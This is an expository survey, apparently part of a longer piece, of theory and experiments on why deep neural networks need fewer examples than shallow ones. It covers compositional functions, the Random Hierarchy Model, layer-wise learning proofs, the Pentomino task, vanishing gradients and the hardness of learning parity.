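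A classifier may also have to fold its input. Suppose class A fills the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and class B fills the ring between radii 2 and 3. An invertible layer, meaning here a continuous map of the plane to itself with a continuous inverse, can stretch and bend the plane, but B will still surround A. Any straight line with all of B on one side also has A on that side, so no linear readout can separate the classes. An invertible layer also cannot merge separate regions into one, and the same kind of map in three dimensions cannot unlink two linked rings. If images lie in separate pieces, as the experiments of Brown and colleagues suggest, an invertible map cannot turn them into a single convex region.

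The four units that compute $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ can separate the disc from the ring with a threshold of 1.7 on $|x_1| + |x_2|$, because this sum is at most 1.41 on the disc and at least 2 on the ring. Lifting one class into an extra dimension also works. But in d dimensions the largest sum on the ball is $\sqrt{d}$, which reaches 2 when d = 4, so a threshold on the sum no longer separates the classes. A network can instead compute the distance from the origin first, as in Eldan and Shamir's construction.

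### Functions built from parts

Zigzags and distances have little in common with a man made of a head and limbs. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied functions that combine parts in stages. One with eight inputs can be computed in three stages:

$$u_i = a_i(x_{2i-1},\, x_{2i}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

$$v_1 = b_1(u_1, u_2), \qquad v_2 = b_2(u_3, u_4)$$

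$$f = g(v_1, v_2)$$

A function of eight inputs can be built from seven functions of two inputs each, arranged in a binary tree. Suppose all the functions have continuous, bounded derivatives up to order m, and the network's error must be at most ε everywhere. To approximate general functions of d inputs with this smoothness, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$ units. If the functions have the tree structure, a deep network whose connections follow the same tree needs on the order of $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units.

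The second bound comes from applying the first to each part. A function of two inputs needs about $\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units, and the tree has d − 1 of them. Because the parts have limited slopes, small errors in the lower parts cause only proportionally small errors at the top. With m = 2, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers of units are:

| Inputs d | Error ε | One hidden layer | Matching tree |
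|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 150 |

The two columns cover different classes of functions. The first gives the network size needed for the hardest smooth functions of d inputs, and one hidden layer might approximate some tree-structured functions with a smaller network. Poggio and colleagues considered it natural to assume that the required size is exponential for tree-structured functions too, but for proofs they relied on particular examples, including those of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir.

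The network's connections need not match the function's tree exactly, as long as they include those of the tree. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, come close to this because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. They also use the same weights at every position, but Poggio and colleagues argue that the small patches matter more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, they trained convolutional networks with and without shared weights, and both did much better than networks whose units took input from the whole layer below. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, found that infinitely wide convolutional networks can also overcome the curse of dimensionality if the function to learn is local.

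### From units to examples

Bengio expected that fewer adjustable numbers would mean fewer examples. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a result of this kind. The learner gets n examples, each consisting of a random input and the value of an unknown function at that input plus some noise. If all we know is that the function has d inputs and smoothness β, the expected squared error of the best possible method shrinks as

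$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

For *Lipschitz* functions, whose slopes are bounded, β is 1. If a function is a composition of Lipschitz parts with at most t inputs each, a suitable deep network trained on n examples reaches a squared error of order $n^{-2/(2+t)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate in general. The rate is $n^{-1/5}$ for a generic function of eight inputs and $n^{-1/2}$ for a tree of two-input parts. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 takes ten billion examples in the first case and ten thousand in the second.

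These ten thousand examples are all the data the learner needs, even though they contain only inputs and final outputs, not the values of the inner functions. So depth can in principle reduce the total data needed for a single task, which sharing a representation across many tasks could not explain. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelet methods, which add up fixed building blocks, learn these compositions more slowly.

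But a method reaches the optimal rate only if its training error comes close to the lowest possible for networks of the permitted size with a suitably limited number of non-zero weights. Schmidt-Hieber left open whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, achieves this. The theorem also doesn't imply that the layers contain recognisable concepts, because many different sets of inner functions give the same composition. For example, doubling the output of one function and halving it again at the start of the next leaves the composition unchanged.

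### Flattening a manifold layer by layer

One can also build an unfolding map directly from data. Psenka, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction*, do this one layer at a time, without the usual training of all layers together:

1. Pick a data point $x_0$ at random and find the largest neighbourhood in which a quadratic surface fits the data well.
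2. Choose a flat plane parallel to the surface at $x_0$, and let P(x) be the projection of a point x onto it.
3. Move each point to $\psi(x)P(x) + (1-\psi(x))\,x$, where $\psi(x) = e^{-\lambda\|x-x_0\|^2}$. Points near $x_0$ end up close to the plane, and distant points hardly move.
4. Work out a map that approximately undoes this step, then repeat the procedure on the new positions.

The flattening steps together form the encoder, and the maps that undo them, applied in reverse order, form the decoder. The network is deep because each layer flattens only one patch. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to standard architectures. It interprets networks such as transformers as optimisation algorithms in which each layer compresses the data a little further.

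Psenka and colleagues proved that if smooth maps can flatten a manifold and restore it, the flattened version is convex. Every point between two codes then decodes to a point on the manifold, much as in hypothesis H3(a). They also proved that no continuous encoder with fewer coordinates allows perfect reconstruction. The manifold has to be smooth, bounded and in one piece, so they treat one class of data at a time. The results don't cover circles, and so exclude factors such as orientation.

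The method also needs examples close to every point of the manifold. Psenka and colleagues cite estimates that the manifold for a single class of handwritten digits has 12 to 14 dimensions. With that many dimensions, halving the distance from any point to its nearest example takes roughly 4,000 to 16,000 times as many examples. So finding the representation still takes a lot of data, as it did when tracing the spiral.

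### Why typical networks fold so little

A network needs carefully chosen weights to produce exponentially many linear regions. If the tent peaks at 1/2 instead of 1, it computes min(x, 1 − x). Its output never exceeds 1/2, and a second copy leaves those values unchanged, so the function still has two pieces however many copies follow.

Montúfar and colleagues pointed out that small changes to the weights do not destroy regions, so a random network has some chance, perhaps tiny, of having very many regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculated that with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth.

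In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits and counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. At the start of training, a network with $N$ units had about $N^2/2$ regions in such a plane. For 100 units that is 5,000, whereas the general upper limit of $2^N$ is about $10^{30}$. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

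The number of regions is therefore a poor explanation for why depth succeeds in practice. The theorems about functions built from parts are less affected, because they don't need an exponential number of pieces. Poggio and colleagues had already called the significance of region counts for approximation an open question.

### Small networks that are hard to find

The results on functions built from parts assume that the function to be learned has such parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is almost always true. They call a function of d inputs *compositionally sparse* if it can be composed from simpler functions that each take only a few inputs and whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of d. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property, essentially because a circuit of simple logic gates can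 compute it.

The assumption of compositional sparsity is then easy to accept, but it cannot explain why some functions are learnable and others are not, because encryption functions are compositionally sparse too. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as modern cryptography assumes, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs.

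The obstacle here is computing time rather than data. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and 1,000 two-input gates. Each gate can compute 16 functions and has at most $1{,}100^2$ choices of inputs, so there are fewer than $10^{7287}$ such circuits. By a standard counting argument, any of them that fits 1.7 million random examples labeled by the true circuit will almost certainly have an error below 1%. But nobody can search through that many candidates, and the cryptographic result rules out an efficient algorithm that works for all circuits as they grow.

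Many narrower classes of functions are learnable, and Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question which compositional structures a network can discover from data. In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) also note that approximation theorems do not explain why a feasible number of examples should be enough.

Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the learner gets separate training examples for each of the function's simple parts. But a photograph labelled "man" has no labels for the head and limbs, so a network has to learn these intermediate concepts from the one label and the regularities in the pixels.

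## How many examples hierarchical data require: simulations and proofs

A network can learn intermediate concepts from the final label alone if each concept makes some labels more likely than others. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied how many examples this takes in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They trained networks on artificial data built in stages, for which they knew every intermediate concept and could count every possible input.

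### The Random Hierarchy Model

Their *Random Hierarchy Model* is a recipe for generating labelled strings of symbols. It imitates the way a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background, the face of eyes and a mouth, and the eyes of edges. Five numbers specify it:

- $n_c$, the number of classes;
- $L$, the number of levels;
- $s$, the number of features in a group;
- $m$, the number of different groups that can stand for the same class or feature;
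- $v$, the number of different features at each level.

Each example starts as a class, which is replaced by one of its m groups of s high-level features, picked at random. Each of these features is then replaced in the same way by one of its own m groups of lower-level features, and so on. After L levels the string has $d = s^L$ symbols. The network is given only these symbols and the class. Two groups that stand for the same feature are *synonyms*. No group stands for two different features, so the string always determines the class. The rules that assign groups to classes and features are random, but they stay the same for the whole data set.

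Here is a small example with two classes, two levels, groups of two, two synonyms each and three features per level. The high-level features are P, Q and R, and the low-level ones are a, b and c.

| Class or feature | Groups that can stand for it |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ, RP |
| Class 2 | QQ, PR |
| P | ab, ca |
| Q | bb, ac |
| R | cc, ba |

One way to make a string of class 1 is to start with RP and replace R with cc and P with ab, which gives ccab. Since ca is a synonym of ab, ccca also belongs to class 1. Changing a single letter can change the class. For example, abbb is in class 1 and bbbb is in class 2.

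The recipe involves three choices between two groups, so each class has $2^3 = 8$ strings. In general, the number of possible inputs is

$$n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)},$$

where the exponent is the number of times the recipe picks a group.

### Deep and shallow networks compared

For each setting of the five numbers, Cagnetta and colleagues generated random rules, trained networks by gradient descent on P different strings, and measured the error on strings outside the training set. They averaged this error over ten sets of rules and initial weights. Their main deep networks were convolutional, with L + 1 layers. Each unit took one group of s features as input, so the connections matched the tree that generated the data. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of that of random guessing. With eight classes, random guessing is wrong 87.5% of the time, so the threshold was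 8.75%.

The number of examples the deep networks needed was close to

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

whatever the value of v. Because $d = s^L$, this is a fixed power of the input length d, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d. With groups of two and $n_c = m = v = 8$, the formulas give:

| Levels L | Input length d | Examples needed, $n_c m^L$ | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
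| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

With three levels, the network learns the task from about one in 4,096 of the possible inputs.

Part of the saving comes from matching the network's connections to the groups of symbols. Fully connected networks, which aren't built around these groups, needed about $2^L$ times as many examples when the groups had two features. That is eight times as many for three levels, but the total is still a fixed power of d. Making these networks deeper than L layers changed little.

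Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs just to reduce the error to 70% of that from random guessing. If that fraction were 1%, the three-level task in the table would take 168,000 examples, 41 times as many as the deep network needs. But Cagnetta and colleagues tested these shallow networks only on strings of four symbols, varying the number of features v with $n_c = m = v$. The number of examples needed grew in proportion to $v^4$, compared with $v^3$ for deep networks. Exponential growth in this number with the length of the string is an extrapolation from this result.

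### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner can find synonyms without ever seeing the high-level features. In the small example, one only has to count how often each opening pair occurs in each class:

| First two letters | Feature | Share of these strings in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | P | 50% |
| bb or ac | Q | 0% |
| cc or ba | R | 100% |

Synonyms have the same share, because the choice between them doesn't depend on the class. Groups that stand for different features usually have different shares, because the rules are random. If the learner replaces every pair with a symbol for its share, a string of four letters becomes a string of two high-level features. In general, the first round of replacement reduces the input from $s^L$ symbols to $s^{L-1}$, and after $L$ rounds only the class is left.

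With few examples, the counts are too noisy for this. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated when the differences between shares become detectable:

1. To get from a class to the group in a given position, the recipe makes L choices with m options each. That gives $m^L$ routes, which end at mv possible groups, so each group has $m^L/(mv)$ routes on average.
2. Since the rules are random, the number of routes varies by roughly its square root. The relative size of the differences between groups, the signal, is therefore $(m^L/(mv))^{-1/2}$.
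3. In a training set of P examples, each combination of a class and a group occurs about $P/(n_c m v)$ times. The relative sampling error, the noise, is $(P/(n_c m v))^{-1/2}$.
4. The signal equals the noise when $P = n_c m^L$.

In the three-level example with eight of everything, each pair has eight routes from each class. The share of a pair's occurrences that fall in a given class therefore typically differs from the 12.5% average by about 35% of that average, or 4.4 percentage points. With 4,096 training examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about eight times, so the sampling error is also about 35%. With ten times as many examples, the sampling error falls to 11%.

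This estimate agrees with the measured number of examples, which suggests that gradient descent relies on these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network that reads only one group, the first step of gradient descent changes the hidden values by amounts that depend only on how often the group occurs with each class. Given enough data, synonyms therefore get the same hidden values.

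They also looked for this in the deep networks by replacing groups in the input with random synonyms. They measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to how much it typically differs between two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means that swapping in synonyms changes the output about as much as switching to an unrelated input, and a ratio near 0 means that it barely changes the output. In the second layer, the ratio for the lowest-level synonyms dropped at around $n_c m^L$ training examples in every setting they tested. In the network trained on the three-level example, the lowest-level synonyms stopped mattering from the second layer onwards, those one level up stopped mattering from the third layer onwards, and so on, all at about the same training-set size.

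If the lowest level is the bottleneck, the levels should appear together, because higher-level features are fewer choices away from the class and so correlate with it more strongly. By the same formula, a network that already had the first level of merged features would need 512 examples for the rest of the task instead of 4,096, so the least abstract representation takes the most examples to learn. A second task that used the same low-level synonyms would also need only about 512 examples, which is the kind of reduction Baxter calculated for shared representations.

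A better algorithm could learn from less data. If a clustering step groups the synonyms after each step of gradient descent, about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples are enough, and Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether standard training can match this. In principle even fewer examples would be enough, but as with circuits, the difficulty is finding the rules. With eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight synonyms for each symbol, there are about $10^{52}$ ways to sort the 64 possible pairs at each level into eight groups of eight. For ten levels, the counting argument used earlier for circuits shows that a learner able to check every possible set of rules would need only about 14,000 examples to get the error below 8.75%, compared with 8.6 billion from the formula $n_c m^L$.

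### Why the hidden layers have to change

A deep network with the right connections can still fail if its weights hardly move during training, which happens when the hidden layers are extremely wide and their outputs have a certain scaling. The network then amounts to a linear readout on a fixed representation. Theorists call this the *lazy* regime, and they call training that changes the hidden layers *feature learning*.

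Cagnetta and colleagues trained lazy convolutional networks with the correct depth and group size on two-level data. The error stayed well above zero even when the training set included nearly every possible string. With small training sets, the lazy networks did about as well as the others, because their fixed representations can also detect correlations between one group and the class. But these representations cannot merge synonyms and pass a shorter string to the next layer. Favero's result that infinitely wide convolutional networks can overcome the curse of dimensionality concerned local functions, whereas here the class depends on every symbol.

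Feature learning also fails if the rules are chosen to make every group equally common in every class. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes learning in this case as virtually impossible in high dimensions, although typical random rules are learnable.

### Saving data without a manifold

In the three-level example with eight of everything, the 16.8 million possible inputs are all the strings of eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, so the data fill the entire space and do not lie near a low-dimensional manifold. The task also isn't smooth, since changing one symbol can change the class, and it depends on all eight symbols. Depth still reduces the number of examples needed to about 4,096, so it can save data without unfolding a manifold.

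The layers in this model give synonyms the same hidden values, so a decoder could not restore the original string. This is closer to the folding described earlier. The network needs fewer examples for two other reasons in Bengio's argument: the data consist of parts that recur in many combinations, and the network computes simple concepts before abstract ones.

Cagnetta and colleagues also argue that a low-dimensional data manifold and a smooth task cannot explain the advantage of deep networks, because kernel machines can exploit both. With realistic manifold dimensions, these properties would overcome the curse of dimensionality only if the task were implausibly smooth.

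The example also shows that learning a label differs from learning a joint distribution. All 16.8 million strings are equally likely, so the eight symbols are independent and unlabelled strings contain no information about the high-level features. The network has to learn those features entirely from the labels. This is an extreme case. In the small example, only 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings ever occur, so a learner could discover some of the structure without labels. Favero showed that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can learn such grammars from unlabelled examples, and that the number of examples they need grows only as a power of d.

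Photographs could still have a manifold. Real images probably have both continuous factors, such as an object's angle and the brightness of the light, and parts made of smaller parts. The model's symbols have nothing that corresponds to the continuous factors. But the fact that a deep network needs little data to recognise a man is not, by itself, evidence that it has unfolded the data.

### A proof for networks trained one layer at a time

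The signal-and-noise estimate explains the experiments but does not prove that a deep network will learn the task. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that deep convolutional networks trained one layer at a time do learn it. Under mild conditions on the rules, about $m^L$ examples are enough, apart from factors that grow much more slowly when the input is long. The number of units and the number of training steps are also fixed powers of the input length.

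Training starts with the layer nearest the input and uses a fresh set of examples for each layer. Each layer first applies a fixed random nonlinear function to a group of s features. Gradient descent then fits a linear readout that predicts the class from the first group alone. The best prediction is the list of class probabilities given that group, so synonymous groups get nearly the same list and other groups get different ones. These lists become the symbols for the next layer.

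The proof rests on a principle that Ren and colleagues expect to apply to other hierarchical tasks. They give three conditions under which training a suitable deep network one layer at a time is enough:

- The final output is correlated with the lower-level parts. The first layer can then learn something before the later layers have learned anything.
- The signal that the lower layers get from the output is clean, so that they do not fit aspects of the task that belong to higher levels. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once the feature is known, the choice of synonym says nothing more about the class.
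- The lower-level features are at least weakly identifiable. A layer that predicts the output well must also produce features that the next layer can use, although they need not be the original ones. Lists of class probabilities are good enough here because they differ between features.

These conditions are sufficient, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that they are necessary.

Each layer needs m times fewer examples than the layer below it. With m = 8 and three levels, the numbers of examples are in the ratio 512 : 64 : 8, so the first layer takes 88% of the data. This agrees with the earlier estimate that the lowest level is the bottleneck.

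The theorem assumes that the group size s is known, so that the network's connections can match the tree. It also describes how the number of examples grows for large problems better than it predicts particular numbers. In the example with eight of everything, the extra factors make the guaranteed number of examples larger than the number of possible inputs, so the evidence for the figure of 4,096 is still the experiments and the estimate. The theorem covers only deep networks. Nobody has proved that shallow networks need exponentially many examples for the Random Hierarchy Model, although the simulations and a heuristic argument suggest that they do.

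For a different family of functions, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both halves. The inputs are d numbers, each 1 or −1. With eight inputs, the simplest such function is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$f_1 = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8$$

$$f_2 = x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8$$

$$f_3 = x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8$$

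If one layer computes products of two inputs, the next can multiply pairs of them to get products of four, and so on. A network whose depth grows as the logarithm of d can learn these functions layer by layer, with both the number of examples and the running time polynomial in d.

Shallower networks cannot even approximate them. If the depth stays fixed while d grows and the number of units grows only as a power of d, the root-mean-square error eventually stays above 1/4, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The proof shows that such a network is close to a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt{d}$. At least a third of the function, measured by its average square, consists of products of $\sqrt{d}$ or more inputs, which such a polynomial cannot reproduce. The lower bound applies only to networks with limited weights and smooth units, so it does not cover the popular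 max(0, z) unit.

### Reducing the dimension in stages

Strings of symbols are a special kind of data. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied continuous inputs instead: d independent numbers, each from a Gaussian distribution. The points spread out in every direction, so these inputs do not lie near a low-dimensional manifold either. The structure is all in the function to be learned, which they call a *single-index Gaussian hierarchical target*. In their worked example it has three steps:

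1. Compute $\sqrt{d}$ weighted sums of the inputs, $z_1, z_2, \ldots$
2. Apply the same cubic polynomial p to each, and combine the results into one number, the index: $h = d^{-1/4}\sum_i a_i\, p(z_i)$.
3. Output tanh(h), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function.

A *multi-index* target has several such numbers h and applies a function to all of them together.

Kernel machines cannot use these steps. They fit the function as a polynomial in the original d inputs, and each additional degree multiplies the number of examples needed by d. A network with one hidden layer can learn the weighted sums, which have $d \times \sqrt{d} = d^{1.5}$ weights and require about that many examples. This reduces the problem to $\sqrt{d}$ dimensions, but the network still has to fit the rest as a polynomial in the z's. With a second hidden layer, the network can also learn h itself. The remaining problem, fitting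 tanh, has one dimension and needs very few examples.

| Method | What it can fit | Examples | With d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine | Quadratic part | $d^2$ | 100 million |
| Kernel machine | Cubic part as well | $d^3$ | 1 trillion |
| Two-layer network | Cubic approximation in the z's | $d^{1.5}$ | 1 million |
| Two-layer network | Next terms, of degree six | $d^3$ | 1 trillion |
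| Three-layer network | Whole function | $d^{1.5}$ | 1 million |

The two- and three-layer networks begin to learn at the same point, but only the three-layer network goes on to learn the whole function. Its first layer reduces the dimension from $d$ to $\sqrt{d}$, and its second reduces it to one.

The thresholds in the table come from a heuristic argument. In their main theorem, Dandi and colleagues proved the successive reductions for three-layer networks trained layer by layer on single-index targets, under several technical assumptions. For deeper targets, they proved only that a network can learn the next feature if the layers below have learned theirs perfectly. In simulations of the worked example, the networks began to learn near $d^{1.5}$ examples, and the three-layer network reached a lower error than any two-layer network could at that stage. Training all the layers together in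 the usual way gave similar results, so the effect does not seem to depend on training them separately.

Tabanelli and colleagues replaced gradient descent with an explicit calculation, which makes the stages easier to analyse. Their main example first computes $d^\varepsilon$ quadratic functions of the d inputs and then a quadratic function of those. The output is a polynomial of degree four in the inputs, so a kernel machine needs about $d^4$ examples. Their *hierarchical spectral method* exploits the two steps:

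1. List all products of two inputs for each example.
2. Build a matrix that records how pairs of these products vary together, weighting each example by its label.
3. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms, which should reveal the first-layer quadratic functions.
4. Compute these functions for every example and repeat the procedure on them.

The first stage should need about $d^{2+\varepsilon}$ examples, because it learns $d^\varepsilon$ functions with about $d^2$ coefficients each. The second should need only $d^{2\varepsilon}$. With d = 100 and ε = 1/2, that is 100,000 examples for the first stage and 100 for the second, compared with 100 million for a kernel machine. Here too, learning the first representation takes nearly all the data.

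In the November 2026 version of the paper, the overall saving depends on a conjecture. Tabanelli and colleagues proved bounds on the relevant parts of the matrices for ε below 1/3, but did not prove that the leading eigenvectors recover the first-layer functions. Their experiments support the conjecture. With ε = 1/2, the error changed near the predicted $d^{2.5}$ examples, and for d = 100 ten eigenvalues were separated from the rest, one for each first-layer function.

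### Predictions for real images and text

Applying these formulas to photographs requires values for m and L, which nobody knows. Cagnetta and colleagues tried this for CIFAR-10, the set of small labelled photographs. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula $n_c m^L$ gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which they found comparable to the number a modern convolutional network needs. This is a weak test, because the predicted range is wide and depends heavily on the assumed number of levels. With four levels, the same formula gives between 6,250 and about 500,000.

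The shape of the learning curve also differs. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the error stays high and then drops sharply around $n_c m^L$ examples, whereas for networks trained on real photographs it usually falls gradually. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some features in real data are much more common than others, which could lead to several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

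A further problem with text is that the model divides every string into groups at the same places, while phrases in real sentences vary in length. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* extends the approach to more flexible grammars and reports that deep networks can also learn their structure from local statistics. Earlier work had shown that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can approximate the calculations for parsing such grammars, but had not addressed how much data they need to learn them.

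The theory also predicts that when a diffusion model generates hierarchical data, the process goes through a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour. Favero found this transition in real images and text. This is more direct evidence for hierarchical structure than the CIFAR-10 estimate, because it does not depend on guessing how many synonyms a feature has. But we cannot infer from it how many photographs a network needs to learn what a man looks like.

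## Why training may not find the intermediate concepts

A network can learn the low-level features of the Random Hierarchy Model because each of them makes some labels more likely than others. In many tasks, low-level features may not be related to the labels in this way. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) proposed a reason why abstract concepts might be especially hard to learn by training.

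Gradient descent adjusts the weights using the *gradient*, a list of how fast the error changes as each weight changes. It can stall where small changes hardly help, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Bengio calls such a point an *effective local minimum*. He suspected that deep networks suffer most from these points because many high-level features use the same low-level ones, so changing a weight in one low-level feature affects every high-level feature that uses it. If so, the reuse that keeps a deep network small also makes it hard to train. In experiments he cites, networks trained from random weights got worse as the number of layers grew.

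### The Pentomino task

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a task to test this idea. Each picture has 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three small shapes of ten possible kinds, most of them pentominoes, which consist of five squares. Each shape has one of four orientations and one of two sizes, and sits in one of 64 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The label is 1 if all three shapes are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. About 213 million different pictures have label 1, because there are 41,664 ways to choose the three blocks, ten ways to choose the kind, and eight ways to choose the orientation and size of each shape.

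They tried kernel machines, nearest neighbours, decision trees, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, as well as networks whose lower layers had first learned to reconstruct unlabelled pictures. Nearly all of these had an error close to 50%, no better than guessing. They did better with a structured network, which applies one small network to every block and passes the results, 11 numbers per block, to a second network. In the version with hints, they first trained the small network to output the kind of shape in each block, or "empty". The errors on new pictures were:

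| Method | 20,000 training pictures | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel machine | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Standard convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Structured network, no hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Structured network, with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

A larger structured network reached 6.7% without hints after an extensive search for good settings. The hints are also data, since they add 64 labels to every picture, or 2.56 million labels for 40,000 pictures.

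A short period of training with hints was enough. One network received them during a single pass through 40,000 pictures, after which its error on new pictures was still 39%. It then trained on the final labels alone and reached zero error by the 18th pass. A structured network without hints still had an error of 27.5% even after more than a million fresh examples. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that much of the difficulty lay in optimisation, though they thought that hints also improved generalisation.

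They also tested how much a good representation helps, by replacing the pixels of each block with a short code. One code had 16 bits: ten for the kind of shape, four for its orientation and two for its size. An ordinary fully connected network learned the task perfectly from this disentangled code. Another code held the same information in 80 bits, one for each combination of kind, orientation and size, and the same type of network had an error of 22.5% with it. This supports Bengio's view that disentangling makes later learning easier. However, a network with a different type of unit learned perfectly from both codes, and a kernel machine still had an error of 35.6% on the disentangled one.

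Later networks solved the task without hints. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) used newer training techniques on a small fully connected network with five hidden layers. It had an error of 1% with the same 80,000 training pictures and solved the task completely with 486,000. Their copy of the original fully connected network also made some progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The Pentomino task therefore shows that the training methods of 2013 often failed to find the intermediate concepts, not that a network needs to be taught them.

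### Gradients that fade on the way down

Some of the newer techniques deal with a general problem of deep networks. The gradient for a weight in the first layer is a product with a factor for every layer above it. Many older networks used the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope is never more than 1/4. In a chain of ten such units with weights of 1, the signal that reaches the bottom is less than a millionth of its original size. Researchers call this the *vanishing gradient* problem. With large weights, the gradient can instead explode. There are several remedies:

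- *Initialisation* sets the random starting weights to a suitable size. If a unit has n inputs, weights with a variance of about 1/n keep the typical size of the signal roughly constant from layer to layer.
- *Rectifiers*, the units that compute max(0, z), have a slope of exactly 1 whenever they are active.
- *Normalisation* rescales each unit's values over a batch of examples to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
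- *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). Its slope in one dimension is 1 + g′(x), and the signal gets through even where g is flat.

In 2013, Bengio reported that deep networks trained directly on large labelled data sets had cut the best error rates in speech and object recognition by 30% to 50%. He also warned that a low training error can hide badly trained lower layers, because the top two layers can memorise the training set if they are large enough. For example, one convolutional network in the Pentomino experiment made no errors on its 80,000 training pictures but was wrong on 44.6% of new ones.

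Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task, called *All-Pairs*. In one version, each picture contains eight symbols of four kinds, and the label is "true" if all the symbols can be paired with others of the same kind. ResNet-34, a standard network with residual connections and normalisation, averaged only 79% accuracy after 100 million examples, so good signal flow was evidently not enough to solve the task. An expert human scored 99%, and another network reached 100%. That network adds up, over the whole picture, how well each small region matches certain learned patterns, which suits the task because the symbols can be paired exactly when there is an even number of each kind. But no network they tried fully solved the version with 14 symbols of seven kinds.

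### Parity, a target that gives no early clues

All-Pairs resembles *parity*, the standard example of a function that is easy to compute but hard to learn by following gradients. In parity, the input is d random bits, and the label depends on whether a certain subset of them contains an even or odd number of ones. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, the label is the product of the bits in the subset. If the subset has three bits, knowing two of them doesn't help predict the label, because the third is equally likely to make the product 1 or −1. The product of any other subset of bits, including any smaller part of the true one, has zero correlation with the label, so learning only part of the subset doesn't improve a network's predictions.

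Forty random examples are almost always enough to identify the right subset of 30 bits, so lack of data is not the obstacle. There are about a billion possible subsets, and each wrong one agrees with a random example half the time. After 40 examples, there is only about one chance in a thousand that any wrong subset still fits. Each example also gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving these equations finds the right subset quickly.

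Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on this task with randomly chosen subsets. The networks had one hidden layer and were large enough to compute any parity. They learned more slowly as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

To explain this, they compared the gradients that different target functions produce at the same weights. Let G² be a bound on the average squared length of the vector that describes how the network's output changes with its weights. If a target is drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of mutually uncorrelated functions, then

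$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\big\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where $F_h(w)$ is the average error for target h at weights w. For the squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through its correlation with the quantities that G² measures. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, so their squared correlations with any fixed function add up to no more than that function's average square. With $2^{30}$ parities, the typical part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is at most G/32,768. This holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it unless G is enormous.

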